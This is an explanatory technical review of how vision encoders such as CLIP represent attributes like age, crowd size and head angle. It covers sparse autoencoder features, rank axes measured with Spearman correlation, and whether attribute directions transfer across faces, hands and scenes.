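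The sparse model averaged 75.6 per cent on six classification tests, compared with 75.1 per cent for an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. It was slightly worse on ImageNet (77.1 against 78.0) and clearly worse at finding the right caption for a photo (59.9 against 62.7). Qin and colleagues suggest that the model concentrates on the main subject of a photo, while captions often mention several things.

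Most of its features respond to both images and text, which makes them easy to name. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and took the words that activated each feature most. They found features for "dog", "British" and "David Beckham".

They also measured the average similarity between all the images that activate a feature, including those that activate it only weakly. The sparser of their two models scored 0.56 on ImageNet, compared with 0.52 for two existing autoencoders and a baseline of 0.49 for the dataset. Training for sparsity roughly doubled the improvement over the baseline, but all the scores were close to the baseline, so a feature's full set of images appears to be much more varied than the few that activate it most strongly.

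Sparse CLIP is a new encoder, so its features don't explain what existing CLIP models have learned. Qin and colleagues also leave open whether its accuracy comes from sparsity or from the extra parameters in the wider output.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a feature belongs to the encoder, retraining the autoencoder should find it again. Fel and colleagues trained the same autoencoder on DINOv2 four times with different random seeds, then paired features across runs to make their directions match as closely as possible. The average cosine between partners was only 0.54. This average could mean that about half the concepts recurred and half were new, as they interpret it, or that every feature pointed about 57 degrees away from its partner.

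Papadimitriou and colleagues found an even lower average, 0.16, across five runs on SigLIP 2. However, the average was 0.92 for the 512 of 4,096 features that accounted for about 99 per cent of all activation, so the instability was almost entirely among rarely active features. This is reassuring for common concepts, but less so for someone looking for a subtle attribute in a general collection of photos.

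Fel and colleagues propose a more stable design, the archetypal autoencoder. Each dictionary direction must be a weighted average of real embeddings, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres, though small deviations are allowed. The average cosine similarity between runs rose to 0.93, and reconstruction was almost as good. In the collage test with SigLIP, archetypal autoencoders scored 96 per cent, while standard ones scored 81 to 83 per cent, hardly better than PCA.

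Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the stability comes from how the dictionaries are initialised and how stability is measured. In the code that Fel and colleagues printed, each feature starts at one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order, so two runs that use the same centres begin with identical dictionaries whatever the random seed. Some of the agreement at the end of training could therefore be left over from the start. This objection doesn't apply to the collage result, which compares features with known objects rather than with another run.

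Features with similar writing directions don't always behave similarly either, because they can respond to different images. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared how the encoder's output changed after removing a feature with how it changed after removing that feature's partner from another run. The two changes nearly matched for 41 per cent of pairs in SigLIP, and for 12 and 70 per cent in two DINOv2 set-ups. None did when Li shuffled the partners. All these autoencoders learned from only 4,000 images, and more data might make them more consistent.

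A dictionary also fits only one version of an encoder. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applied an autoencoder trained on the original CLIP to a fine-tuned copy. Only 19 per cent of the active features overlapped with the original ones, and the reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the embeddings.

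### Features that split, absorb each other or mix

Absorption can make an autoencoder feature with a convincing name inactive on some of the images that the name should cover. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for elderly people and another for Santa Claus. Santa is always elderly, so training can build "elderly" into the Santa feature and leave the elderly feature inactive for pictures of Santa. The reconstruction is just as good, and fewer features are active.

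A general feature can also split into several specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026), which studies language models, compares the loss with and without splitting in a simplified case. Suppose k specific features would be active at once, each differing from a shared general direction by an amount α. Using all of them gives a penalty of λk and no error. Using only the general feature gives a penalty of λ and an error of α²k, so the total loss is lower than with the specific features when λ(k − 1) is greater than α²k. The level of detail in a dictionary therefore depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

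Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to address both problems. A small group of features must reconstruct the embedding by itself, as must a larger group that contains the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. Because the small group has to represent the whole embedding, this encourages it to learn general features that work without the more specific ones. In language models, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found less overlap between features and better isolation of single concepts. On CLIP, Matryoshka autoencoders generally had higher single-meaning scores than BatchTopK alone for dictionaries of the same size, but explained 2 or 3 percentage points less of the variance.

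Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the differences between runs. Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted combination of features from the other run, which should work if the feature had merely split. In SigLIP, this increased the number of successful replacements only from 1,057 to 1,104 out of 2,560.

A feature's name may also describe only part of what activates it. One Sparse CLIP feature responds to both dog roses and rose hips, which are parts of the same plant. Stevens and colleagues found a larger mismatch when they looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2. The closest candidate responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. Someone who tested it only on the Brazilian pictures would have misnamed it.

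Mixtures are harder to spot when attributes tend to occur together in the data. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features for "bearded", "glasses" and "blondes" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In a CLIP-based gender classifier, the "bearded" and "glasses" features were associated with predictions of "male", and the "blondes" feature with "female". The "glasses" feature might respond only to glasses, which more of the men in the photos may wear, or it might also respond to something about male faces. We can't tell which from its top images if most of them show men in glasses.

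### One age feature or several age bands?

An autoencoder could represent age with a single feature whose activation rises steadily from childhood to old age, or with separate features for children, young adults and elderly people. The sparsity penalty can favour separate features even if ageing moves embeddings along a straight line.

To see why, suppose a young face has the embedding f, and ageing adds up to one unit of d, where f and d have length one and are at right angles. One possible dictionary has a "face" feature, f, and an "age" feature, d. Another has a "young face" feature, f, and an "old face" feature, (f + d)/√2. Both reconstruct every face exactly, but their total activations differ:

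| Face | Embedding | "Face" and "age" | "Young face" and "old face" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | f | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Middle-aged | f + 0.5d | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 |
| Old | f + d | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 |

The penalty is proportional to the total, so training would push the dictionary toward "young face" and "old face" features. Adding a "middle-aged face" feature would reduce the middle total further, to 1.12, so a larger dictionary could divide age into more bands. The age direction still exists in the embeddings even though no single feature represents it, so finding age bands would not show that age is non-linear.

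The evidence from CLIP is indirect. SpLiCE has to describe age in bands, because words such as "toddler" and "teenager" each cover a range of ages. Its vectors for antonyms are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that CLIP's text encoder doesn't place "young" and "old" at opposite ends of one axis. The face features reported for CelebA are also mostly categories, such as "bearded" and "blondes", although this may partly be because categories are easier to name from a handful of top images. A graded age feature would be easy to mistake for an "elderly" feature, because its top images would all show elderly people.

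Photos of people whose ages are known could show whether a feature is graded or covers only one age band. The average activation of a graded feature would keep rising with age, while that of a feature for a middle band would rise and then fall. If age is divided into bands, a regression on the features' activations could combine them into a single score, but fitting it would again require age labels.

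## How well one line orders age and other graded attributes

In a 2025 study of rankability, Sonthalia and colleagues used seven encoders and nine labelled datasets to measure how well a single direction sorts faces from young to old. They also tested six other graded attributes: crowd size, aesthetic rating, the decade a photo was taken, and the three angles of a person's head. For most attributes, a single direction recovered nearly all the order they could extract from the embeddings, but it did badly on heads turned or tilted to one side.

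### Measuring the order

Sonthalia and colleagues call a direction v a rank axis for age if v·x₁ ≥ v·x₂ whenever the person in image 1 is at least as old as the person in image 2. A single pair of faces in the wrong order breaks this condition, so in practice they measure how nearly a direction meets it. They fit v by linear regression on training images, sort unseen images by projection score, and compare the result with the true order using Spearman's rank correlation:

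ρ = 1 − 6Σᵢdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of images and dᵢ is the difference between image i's positions in the two orders. With five faces, swapping two neighbours gives a ρ of 0.9, while swapping the youngest and the oldest gives −0.6. (This formula assumes that no two images share a label. With ties, ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.)

If ages and scores follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, a ρ of 0.86 means that two randomly chosen faces are in the right order about 84 per cent of the time. A ρ of 0.43 corresponds to 65 per cent and a ρ of 0.22 to 57 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

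The study compares each result with three reference scores. The first comes from an encoder with random weights and shows how well regression can order images when the encoder has learned nothing. The second comes from a nonlinear regressor, a small two-layer network trained on the frozen embeddings, and estimates how much information about the order the embeddings contain in any form. The third comes from fine-tuning the whole encoder to predict the attribute and estimates how much the encoder's architecture could learn.

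### Results for seven attributes

These are the average values of ρ across the seven encoders:

| Attribute (dataset) | Straight line | Untrained | Nonlinear | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.861 | 0.266 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.766 | 0.199 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech A) | 0.734 | 0.120 | 0.749 | 0.689 |
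| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech B) | 0.869 | 0.135 | 0.887 | 0.840 |
| Head pitch (Kinect) | 0.803 | 0.405 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Head yaw (Kinect) | 0.434 | 0.078 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
| Head roll (Kinect) | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.326 | 0.859 |
| Aesthetics (AVA) | 0.653 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Aesthetics (KonIQ-10k) | 0.761 | 0.435 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
| Decade (Historical Color Images) | 0.680 | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.722 |

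On Adience, the straight line achieves 97 per cent of the nonlinear regressor's improvement over an untrained encoder. Sonthalia and colleagues treat the nonlinear and fine-tuned scores as upper bounds, but they are only estimates. On ShanghaiTech A, which has 300 training photos, fine-tuning did worse than the straight line, probably because a large network easily overfits so few examples.

The lower score on UTKFace may reflect the ages sampled rather than faces that are harder to judge. The study used only people aged 21 to 60 from UTKFace, while Adience covers the whole lifespan in eight groups, which *MiVOLO* (2023) lists as 0–2, 4–6, 8–13, 15–20, 25–32, 38–43, 48–53 and 60–100. Telling a toddler from a pensioner is easy, and the gaps between groups remove many of the closest comparisons.

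CLIP encoders ordered age best, scoring 0.898 to 0.928 on Adience, while the other encoders scored 0.723 to 0.871, with DINOv2 at 0.853. The advantage holds for encoders of the same design, as a ResNet-50 scored 0.898 with CLIP training and 0.723 without it. This fits the idea that captions mentioning age help create an age direction, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so captions may not explain the whole gap. For crowd size, the best CLIP and non-CLIP encoders scored about the same.

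### Why sideways head angles fail

The head-angle data come from 24 videos of people rotating their heads in front of a Kinect depth camera, and the study held out six for testing. Pitch is nodding, yaw is turning left and right, and roll is tilting the head towards a shoulder. Fine-tuned encoders ordered the pictures well by all three angles, so the pictures contain information about them.

DINOv2 did far better than CLIP on yaw and roll. It scored 0.804 for yaw, compared with 0.440 for the best CLIP encoder, and 0.512 for roll, compared with 0.090. But CLIP did well on pitch, scoring 0.86 to 0.92. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that an encoder orders an attribute better if its training data vary more in that attribute. By itself, this doesn't easily explain why CLIP orders pitch better than yaw, since people in photographs surely turn their heads sideways at least as often as they nod.

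Mirror images may partly explain this. Flipping a photo reverses yaw and roll but leaves pitch unchanged, and a caption that fits a photo usually fits its mirror image too. CLIP's training therefore does little to make the encoder distinguish left from right. An encoder could still represent how far a head is turned regardless of direction, but that would hardly help order the yaw labels, which run from −75 to +75 degrees.

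The embedding contains some of the order that a straight line misses, and a nonlinear regressor can recover it. For one CLIP encoder, the yaw score rose from 0.120 with a straight line to 0.530 with the nonlinear regressor. For pitch in DINOv2, it rose from 0.716 to 0.986. Training can also make an attribute harder to order with a straight line. In ConvNeXt V2, an image-only encoder, a straight line scored 0.550 on roll in the untrained version and 0.298 in the trained one.

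### How few examples are enough

Regression needs far fewer labels than these datasets provide. About 1,000 photos were nearly enough for Adience. For aesthetic ratings in AVA, a similar result took 8,000 to 16,000 of the roughly 230,000 photos, depending on the encoder.

With only a handful of photos, subtracting the embedding of one extreme from that of the other works better than regression. Two photos from Adience, one from each end of the age range, gave an average ρ of about 0.75, while regression on equally few labelled photos scored close to zero. With more photos averaged at each end, subtraction matched or beat regression up to about 1,000 images, after which regression did better. The researchers picked the extremes using the dataset's labels, to imitate someone who finds photos of a baby and an elderly person with a web search.

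In high dimensions, a direction can point well away from the ideal one and still sort faces well, which is why two photos can be enough despite the many accidental differences between them. In the earlier example, embeddings lie three times as far from their group's mean as the two means lie from each other, and the two-photo direction has a cosine of only 0.23 with the difference of means. If the distance between the means is 1, they are 0.23 apart along the two-photo direction. If the accidental variation is spread evenly over 512 dimensions, faces within a group have a standard deviation of only 3/√512, or 0.13, along that direction. A random old face would then outscore a random young one about 89 per cent of the time.

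Directions built from captions need no labelled photos, but they score lower than regression on other datasets as well as Adience. Averaged over the three CLIP encoders, the best text-difference direction scored 0.600 on UTKFace, compared with 0.817 for regression. The gap was wider for the decade of a photo, at 0.449 against 0.790. These caption scores are higher than a user without labels should expect, because they come from the best of 100 caption pairs, and finding that pair takes labelled images.

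A later study, *Zero-Shot Rankability*, confirms that this is a weakness of CLIP-type encoders. Axes derived from text reached 61 per cent of the performance of supervised axes in those encoders, compared with 90 per cent in multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. The paper attributes the higher figure to a smaller modality gap and to embeddings that change with the user's instruction. A user can therefore ask such a model about age before it produces the embedding, which isn't possible with an ordinary CLIP image encoder.

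### Two age axes at an angle of 69 degrees

If an axis measures age in general, it should also order faces from a dataset that it wasn't fitted to. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this by swapping axes between their two age datasets:

| Axis fitted to | ρ on UTKFace | ρ on Adience |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Adience | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The cosine between the two axes is 0.36, which is an angle of about 69 degrees. Axes so far apart can still agree about many faces, because the cosine gives every dimension equal weight, while the order of a set of faces depends only on dimensions in which those faces differ. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the correlation between the scores from directions v and w is

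vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

The correlation between images' scores along two directions equals the cosine between those directions if the embeddings vary equally and independently in every dimension. Suppose instead that the embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a variance of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The directions (0.825, 0.566) and (0.825, −0.566) then have a cosine of 0.36, but their scores have a correlation of 0.99.

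Axes that are almost at right angles can also give related scores. The crowd-size axis from UCF-QNRF has a cosine of 0.02 with the Adience age axis, yet its scores for Adience's faces correlated with age at ρ = −0.39, so younger people tended to score higher. The transfer score of 0.55 is less impressive given that an axis for an unrelated attribute produced a correlation more than two-thirds as strong.

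Dataset bias is one likely reason the age axes differ. If each axis partly reflects something that correlates with age only in its own dataset, it should do worse on the other dataset, and an axis fitted to both should avoid much of that drop.

The axes could also differ without any bias. Skin, hair and face shape all change with age, and if they change together, regression can weight them in many ways with nearly the same result. But each of these equivalent axes should order images from the other dataset almost as well as images from its own. Fitting axes to two random halves of one dataset would help separate the explanations, because equivalent axes could still have a low cosine there, but a difference between datasets could not be the cause.

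The fall from 0.91 to 0.55 on Adience is too large for equivalent axes alone to explain. The overlap between the UTKFace age axis and the image-quality axis also suggests bias. Equivalent axes may still explain part of the angle.

Transfer also worked better from Adience to UTKFace than in the other direction. Sonthalia and colleagues think the most likely cause is a difference in dataset quality. A simpler explanation is that the UTKFace axis was derived only from adults aged 21 to 60, but was used to order toddlers and schoolchildren in Adience.

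*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (Paplhám and Franc, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that UTKFace is simply a poor training set. Whole networks were trained to estimate age on each of six datasets, not including Adience, and those trained on UTKFace were among the best at generalising to the others. The results also show that age estimation depends heavily on the training data even when the model isn't restricted to a straight line. When tested on UTKFace, the standard network had an average error of 4.4 years if trained on UTKFace, and between 5.7 and 12.1 years if trained on one of the other five datasets.

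A cosine of 0.36 is fairly ordinary for axes of this kind. The cosines among the three crowd-size axes ranged from 0.26 to 0.54, and the cosine between the two aesthetics axes was 0.29. Cosine also predicted transfer poorly. Among pairs of axes for the same attribute with cosines between 0.26 and 0.36, transfer scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports average similarities of about 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for the same concept and 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different concepts. The cosine for the age axes falls between these ranges, though the paper compares difference vectors, not regression weights. Age seems to transfer unusually widely, since Sonthalia and colleagues later found that its direction usually transfers even between faces and hands.

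### Whose idea of age the labels record

The axes measure age only as well as the labels they are based on, and neither dataset relies on birth dates. According to the UTKFace website, an algorithm called DEX estimated the ages and a human annotator then checked them. DEX is a set of neural networks trained partly on labels of apparent age, meaning how old people look to others, according to ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page.

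People labelled every Adience photo by hand. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that they used the images and any available context, and *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) describes the labels as apparent age. A caption or album title might sometimes have revealed a person's real age, so the labels probably mix apparent and real age.

An axis fitted to such labels should place a young-looking fifty-year-old among people in their forties. That is useful for sorting an album by how old people look, but not for estimating their real ages. If DEX also overestimated the ages of people with glasses in UTKFace and the annotator missed it, the regression would learn that error, and its predictions would match test labels containing the same error. The score of 0.81 may therefore be partly due to errors that the axis shares with DEX.

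### Order without equal spacing

Spearman's correlation ignores the distances between scores. An axis that gave people aged 20, 40 and 60 scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 would have a perfect ρ, although it would place the 40-year-old far closer to the 20-year-old than to the 60-year-old. A high ρ can therefore accompany large errors. Linear regression on embeddings from the largest CLIP encoder ordered UCF-QNRF's photos by crowd size with a ρ of 0.86, but its counts were wrong by an average of 246 people. CLIP-EBC, a system built for counting crowds, was wrong by an average of 80.

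Age does better on this stricter measure. Regression on the same encoder's embeddings had an average error of 4.25 years on UTKFace, close to the 4.23 years achieved by *MiVOLO*, a dedicated age estimator that also uses pictures of the body. The nonlinear regressor reduced the error only to 4.10 years, so adults' ages are fairly evenly spaced along the regression direction, at least on average.

Even this doesn't show that faces follow a straight path through the embedding space as they age. Regression only needs age to increase at a constant rate along one direction, and the path can curve in others. If ageing moved an embedding along the curve (a, a²), where a is age, the first coordinate would still give the age exactly.

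In *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) found direct evidence that CLIP-style encoders represent a related attribute, the year in which an object first appeared, along a curved path. They ran a caption for every year from 1700 to 2024 through the text encoders of CLIP and EVA-CLIP, a related model. The embeddings lay along a curve, with later years further along it. About 13 dimensions captured most of the information about time, whereas a perfectly straight path would need only one.

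When Tekaya and colleagues reduced CLIP's caption embeddings to a single dimension, the order of the years closely matched their true order (ρ = 0.96). They used kernel PCA with a cosine kernel, which is equivalent to ordinary PCA for vectors of length one, so this is the order along a straight direction. Some of the match might come from the digits in the captions rather than from knowledge of old and new objects. But photographs also lay close to the curve. The researchers used it to date more than 10,000 pictures of cars, phones, ships and other objects, with an average error of 8.8 years for CLIP, compared with 9.5 when they chose the year whose caption matched best. The curve brought no such improvement for EVA-CLIP.

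A straight line can perfectly order points that lie on a curve. For example, four points at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees on a half-circle of radius 1 have scores of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 along the straight line between its ends. The middle step between scores is twice as long as the others, although all three steps along the curve are equal. The midpoint of the straight line is also 1 unit away from the curve, so an embedding moved halfway along the line would end up far from any real example.

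Ranking scores can't detect this problem, because ranking never moves an embedding. They also don't show whether a model uses the order that regression can recover from its embeddings. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) studies cases where the internal vectors of multimodal language models contain information about order that the models' answers don't reflect.

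## Whether one direction holds across different kinds of image

An age direction computed from one collection of face photos also works on another, though less well. Hands are a harder test, because they also age but look very different from faces. An encoder could represent age with one direction for both, or with a separate direction for each. If they are separate, a direction computed from face photos is of little use for other kinds of photo.

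### Three meanings of "linear"

Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish three properties that researchers call "linear". To state them in slightly simplified form, let φ(p, young) and φ(p, old) be the embeddings of two photos that differ only in the subject's age, where p stands for everything else in the photo.

- **Separability:** some w and b give w·φ(p, old) + b > 0 and w·φ(p, young) + b < 0 for every p.
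- **A shared direction of change:** φ(p, old) − φ(p, young) = αₚv for every p. The direction v is always the same, but the length of the step, αₚ > 0, can vary.
- **Additive parts:** φ(p, old) − φ(p, young) = v for every p, and the same holds for every other attribute.

In each row of this example, the first number separates young from old, but the changes agree more closely from one row to the next:

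| Property | Person A, young → old | Person B, young → old | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable only | (0, 0) → (1, 2) | (0, 1) → (1, −1) | (1, 2) and (1, −2) |
| Shared direction | (0, 0) → (1, 0) | (0, 1) → (3, 1) | (1, 0) and (3, 0) |
| Additive parts | (0, 0) → (1, 0) | (0, 1) → (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |

If an embedding is a sum of parts, one for each attribute, then making the same change to an attribute always moves embeddings in the same direction. This shared direction usually makes images with and without the attribute linearly separable, but it may not if other attributes move embeddings along the same line. Suppose an embedding is a single number, ageing adds 1 to it and a new background adds 5. Starting from 0, the young photos are at 0 and 5 and the old ones at 1 and 6, so no threshold separates them. With hundreds of dimensions, attributes can normally move embeddings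 in different enough directions to avoid this.

Trager and colleagues point out that an arbitrary set of embeddings will not split into additive parts. For example, ten adjectives and ten nouns make 100 combinations, whose embeddings could spread over 99 dimensions around their mean. If each embedding is the sum of an adjective vector and a noun vector, the embeddings occupy at most 18 dimensions.

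Lee and colleagues stress in their survey that all three properties depend on the model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature alone can change the result. In one of their examples, a small language model was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its internal vectors were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but 99 per cent accurate at telling one player's stones from the opponent's.

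### Faces and hands, dots and digits

In 2026, Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 encoders, including 15 from the CLIP and SigLIP families, for a shared direction of change. They studied ten changes, such as young to old and two to three, each across visually distinct groups of images called regimes. Age had two regimes, faces from UTKFace and photos of hands. The change from two to three had four regimes, which were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots.

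Within each regime, they paired "before" and "after" images with similar embeddings, then measured how well the changes agreed:

consistency = average over k of cos(Δₖ, v₋ₖ)

Here Δₖ is the difference between the two embeddings in pair k, and v₋ₖ is the average difference across all other pairs. Comparisons between regimes used v from one regime and the differences Δₖ from another. An encoder passed a test if its consistency was significantly higher than it was for random pairs of images.

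| Change | Passed within a regime (%) | Passed across regimes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Young → old | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| Foggy → sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 |
| Ancient → modern | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Bright → dark | 99.5 | 77.2 |
| Ripe → unripe | 100.0 | 68.5 |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Two → three | 100.0 | 46.9 |
| Cooked → raw | 97.8 | 44.7 |
| Dry → wet | 97.8 | 18.3 |
| All tests | 99.1 | 52.2 |

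Sonthalia and colleagues use the term "fragmented linearity" for directions that are consistent within regimes but inconsistent across them. The overall figure of 52.2 per cent gives more weight to attributes with many regimes. If all ten changes counted equally, the average would be 67 per cent.

Age passed 87 of 92 cross-regime tests, but these covered only two regimes, faces and hands. Each encoder had one test from faces to hands and one from hands to faces. The researchers suggest that age transfers because wrinkles look similar on both. If so, the direction may partly represent wrinkled skin and might not transfer to silhouettes or simple drawings of people.

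The matching is also imperfect. The photos in a pair show different people, and the researchers matched them by distance in the same embedding they were testing. This works only if photos with nearby embeddings are alike in everything except age. Matching can't remove a difference that affects a whole group, such as different lighting in the photos of older hands.

### How much the directions agree

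A direction can pass these tests while agreeing only slightly with the changes in another regime. If there are 74 pairs per regime, as there were for age, and the individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average cosine of about 0.04 is enough to pass.

One of the CLIP encoders passed all 12 cross-regime tests for the change from two to three with these values:

| Direction from | Tested on dots | Tested on fingers | Tested on digits | Tested on spheres |
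|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

These values understate the agreement between regimes because the images in each pair also differ in ways unrelated to number. Even within a regime, the values are only 0.51 to 0.74. Dividing each cross-regime value by the within-regime value in the same column roughly corrects for this and estimates the cosine between the two regimes' average directions. The estimates are 0.15 to 0.41, so the directions are about 66 to 81 degrees apart. For a SigLIP encoder, the same calculation gives 0.26 to about 0.7, with dots and spheres agreeing best. An encoder trained on labelled categories passed only four of the 12 tests, and its estimates for those four are about 0.1 or lower.

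Encoders with more consistent directions within regimes also tended to have more consistent ones across regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues see this as a sign that better encoders are moving towards shared, abstract directions, though they don't claim that one causes the other. But poorly matched pairs lower both measures, so the correlation could appear even if the angles between regimes were the same in every encoder. Poor matching doesn't explain the gap between the CLIP encoder and the one trained on categories, which remains after the correction.

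A direction from one regime can still help classify images in another. When the researchers tested this for three of the changes, accuracy was higher in encoders whose directions were more consistent across regimes. They first estimated the midpoint of the new regime from five images per class. Similarly, someone using a direction found from faces to sort hands into young and old would need a few labelled hands to set the boundary.

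### The same edit applied to five scenes

Editing an image avoids the problem of matching different photos. In *StyleComposer*, Lee, Kang and Ahn (2026) generated five scenes, including a lighthouse, a cat by a window and a ship. They rotated each scene's colours around the colour wheel in 23 steps and regenerated each scene in 12 styles, such as mosaic, felt and stained glass. For each scene and type of edit, they averaged the directions in which the edits moved the scene's embedding in one CLIP encoder, then compared these averages between scenes.

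The mean cosine between pairs of scenes was 0.24 for colour (range 0.03 to 0.46) and 0.37 for texture (range 0.20 to 0.58). Lee, Kang and Ahn conclude that the same edit moves the embedding differently depending on the scene, so they built their image generator to control colour and texture outside the embedding.

The colour result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each scene started with a different palette, so the same hue rotation produced different colours in each. Averaged over the whole colour wheel, the edits mostly move an embedding away from the scene's original colours. The directions would therefore differ between scenes even if the encoder represented colour as a perfectly additive part of the embedding.

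The texture test is fairer because every scene started as a photograph and ended in the same 12 styles. An encoder with additive parts would give a cosine close to 1, but the test gave 0.37. However, regenerating a scene can change other details, which would lower the cosine.

A direction averaged over many kinds of image should transfer better than one computed from a single kind. If the directions for many scenes all had cosines of 0.37 with one another, their average would have a cosine of √0.37, or 0.61, with the direction for a new scene.

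### Why new combinations would need additive parts

An encoder trained on photos of sliced bread and whole bananas should ideally recognise a sliced banana. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* proves that, under certain assumptions, an encoder can do this perfectly only if its embeddings are sums of parts at right angles to one another.

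The proof assumes a fixed encoder and several attributes with two values each. Gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each attribute on some of the combinations of values. The classifiers must label every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from. In one version, the permitted sets contain just over half of all combinations. In another, they contain a starting combination and, for each attribute, one combination that differs from it only in that attribute.

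To see why the angle matters, suppose ageing adds (1, 0) to an embedding and smiling adds (0.6, 0.8):

| Face | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Young, neutral | (0, 0) |
| Old, neutral | (1, 0) |
| Old, smiling | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Young, smiling | (0.6, 0.8) |

Suppose we train an age classifier on the first three faces. Gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which here is the vertical line where the first number is 0.5. The young, smiling face has a first number of 0.6, so the classifier labels it old. If smiling added (0, 1) instead, the classifier would label all four faces correctly.

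If the overlap were smaller, for example if smiling added (0.3, 0.95), the classifier would still label every face correctly. But it would be less certain that the smiling young face was young than if it had trained on a different set of three. The theorem requires exact right angles because it requires these probabilities to be identical.

The embeddings of real encoders are only partly additive. On mostly synthetic images covering every combination of attributes, a sum of parts explained 40 to 60 per cent of the relevant variance in the embeddings, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The embedding changes for different attributes were also closer to perpendicular than in an untrained encoder, where their average cosine was 0.32. Encoders with more additive embeddings did better on combinations that were absent from their probes' training data.

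If we treat "face or hand" as another attribute, the theorem implies that an encoder that generalises perfectly would use the same age step for faces and hands. It doesn't show that training produces such an encoder, and an encoder that isn't exactly additive could still handle most new combinations well.

### Adding parts on a sphere

To keep the result on the sphere where CLIP's embeddings lie, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, add the parts on a flat surface that touches it:

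1. Find the mean μ, the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared distance to the embeddings, measured along the surface.
2. Map each embedding u onto the flat surface that touches the sphere at μ. With θ as the angle between u and μ, this gives t = θ(u − (μ·u)μ) / ‖u − (μ·u)μ‖.
3. Average the vectors t over all images that share an adjective, such as "red", and over all images that share a noun, such as "car". Images that fit their captions better get more weight.
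4. Add an adjective's vector to a noun's vector to get v, and map the sum back onto the sphere as cos(‖v‖)μ + sin(‖v‖)v/‖v‖.

This gives an embedding for a blue apple even if the collection contains no blue apples, as long as it contains other blue things and other apples.

Berasi and colleagues report that their method classifies better than a flat version of it, and conclude that straight-line structure is not enough for images. According to the supplement to *Not Only Text*, the method identified the adjective correctly for 36.3 per cent of photos in a shoe dataset, compared with 24.1 per cent for CLIP's captions. In a broader dataset of objects and their states, the captions did better, with 33.0 per cent correct compared with 28.1 per cent for the method.

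Because of the sphere's curvature, the same change can point in different directions from different starting points. In an extreme case, where age and regime both move embeddings around one circle, the cosine between equal age steps from two points 60 degrees apart is only 0.5. But if age instead turns each embedding by 30 degrees towards a vector at right angles to both starting points, the cosine is 0.97. Curvature is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement that Lee, Kang and Ahn measured.

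Recognising new combinations of attributes is also weaker evidence than it seems that embeddings are sums of parts. Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, found that scoring an image separately for its adjective and its noun was enough to recognise new combinations. In a flat space this is almost the same as scoring the image embedding x against the sum of the adjective vector a and the noun vector n, because x·(a + n) = x·a + x·n. A classifier can therefore recognise a new combination by reading each attribute separately, even if the image's embedding isn't the sum of two parts.

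Like the difference of means, the averages pick up whatever accompanies an attribute in the photos. When Berasi and colleagues turned some of their composed embeddings into pictures, they found that "boat" was associated with water and "inflated" with round objects.

### Scenes with several objects

When a picture contains two objects, CLIP's embedding is roughly the sum of a vector for each. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, estimated an object's vector by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it. On one synthetic dataset, the sums explained 75 per cent of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, compared with 47 per cent for an untrained encoder. Giving each object a separate vector for each position raised CLIP's figure to 84 per cent. They also subtracted one object's vector and added another's, and on a second dataset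 the resulting embedding matched the intended scene every time.

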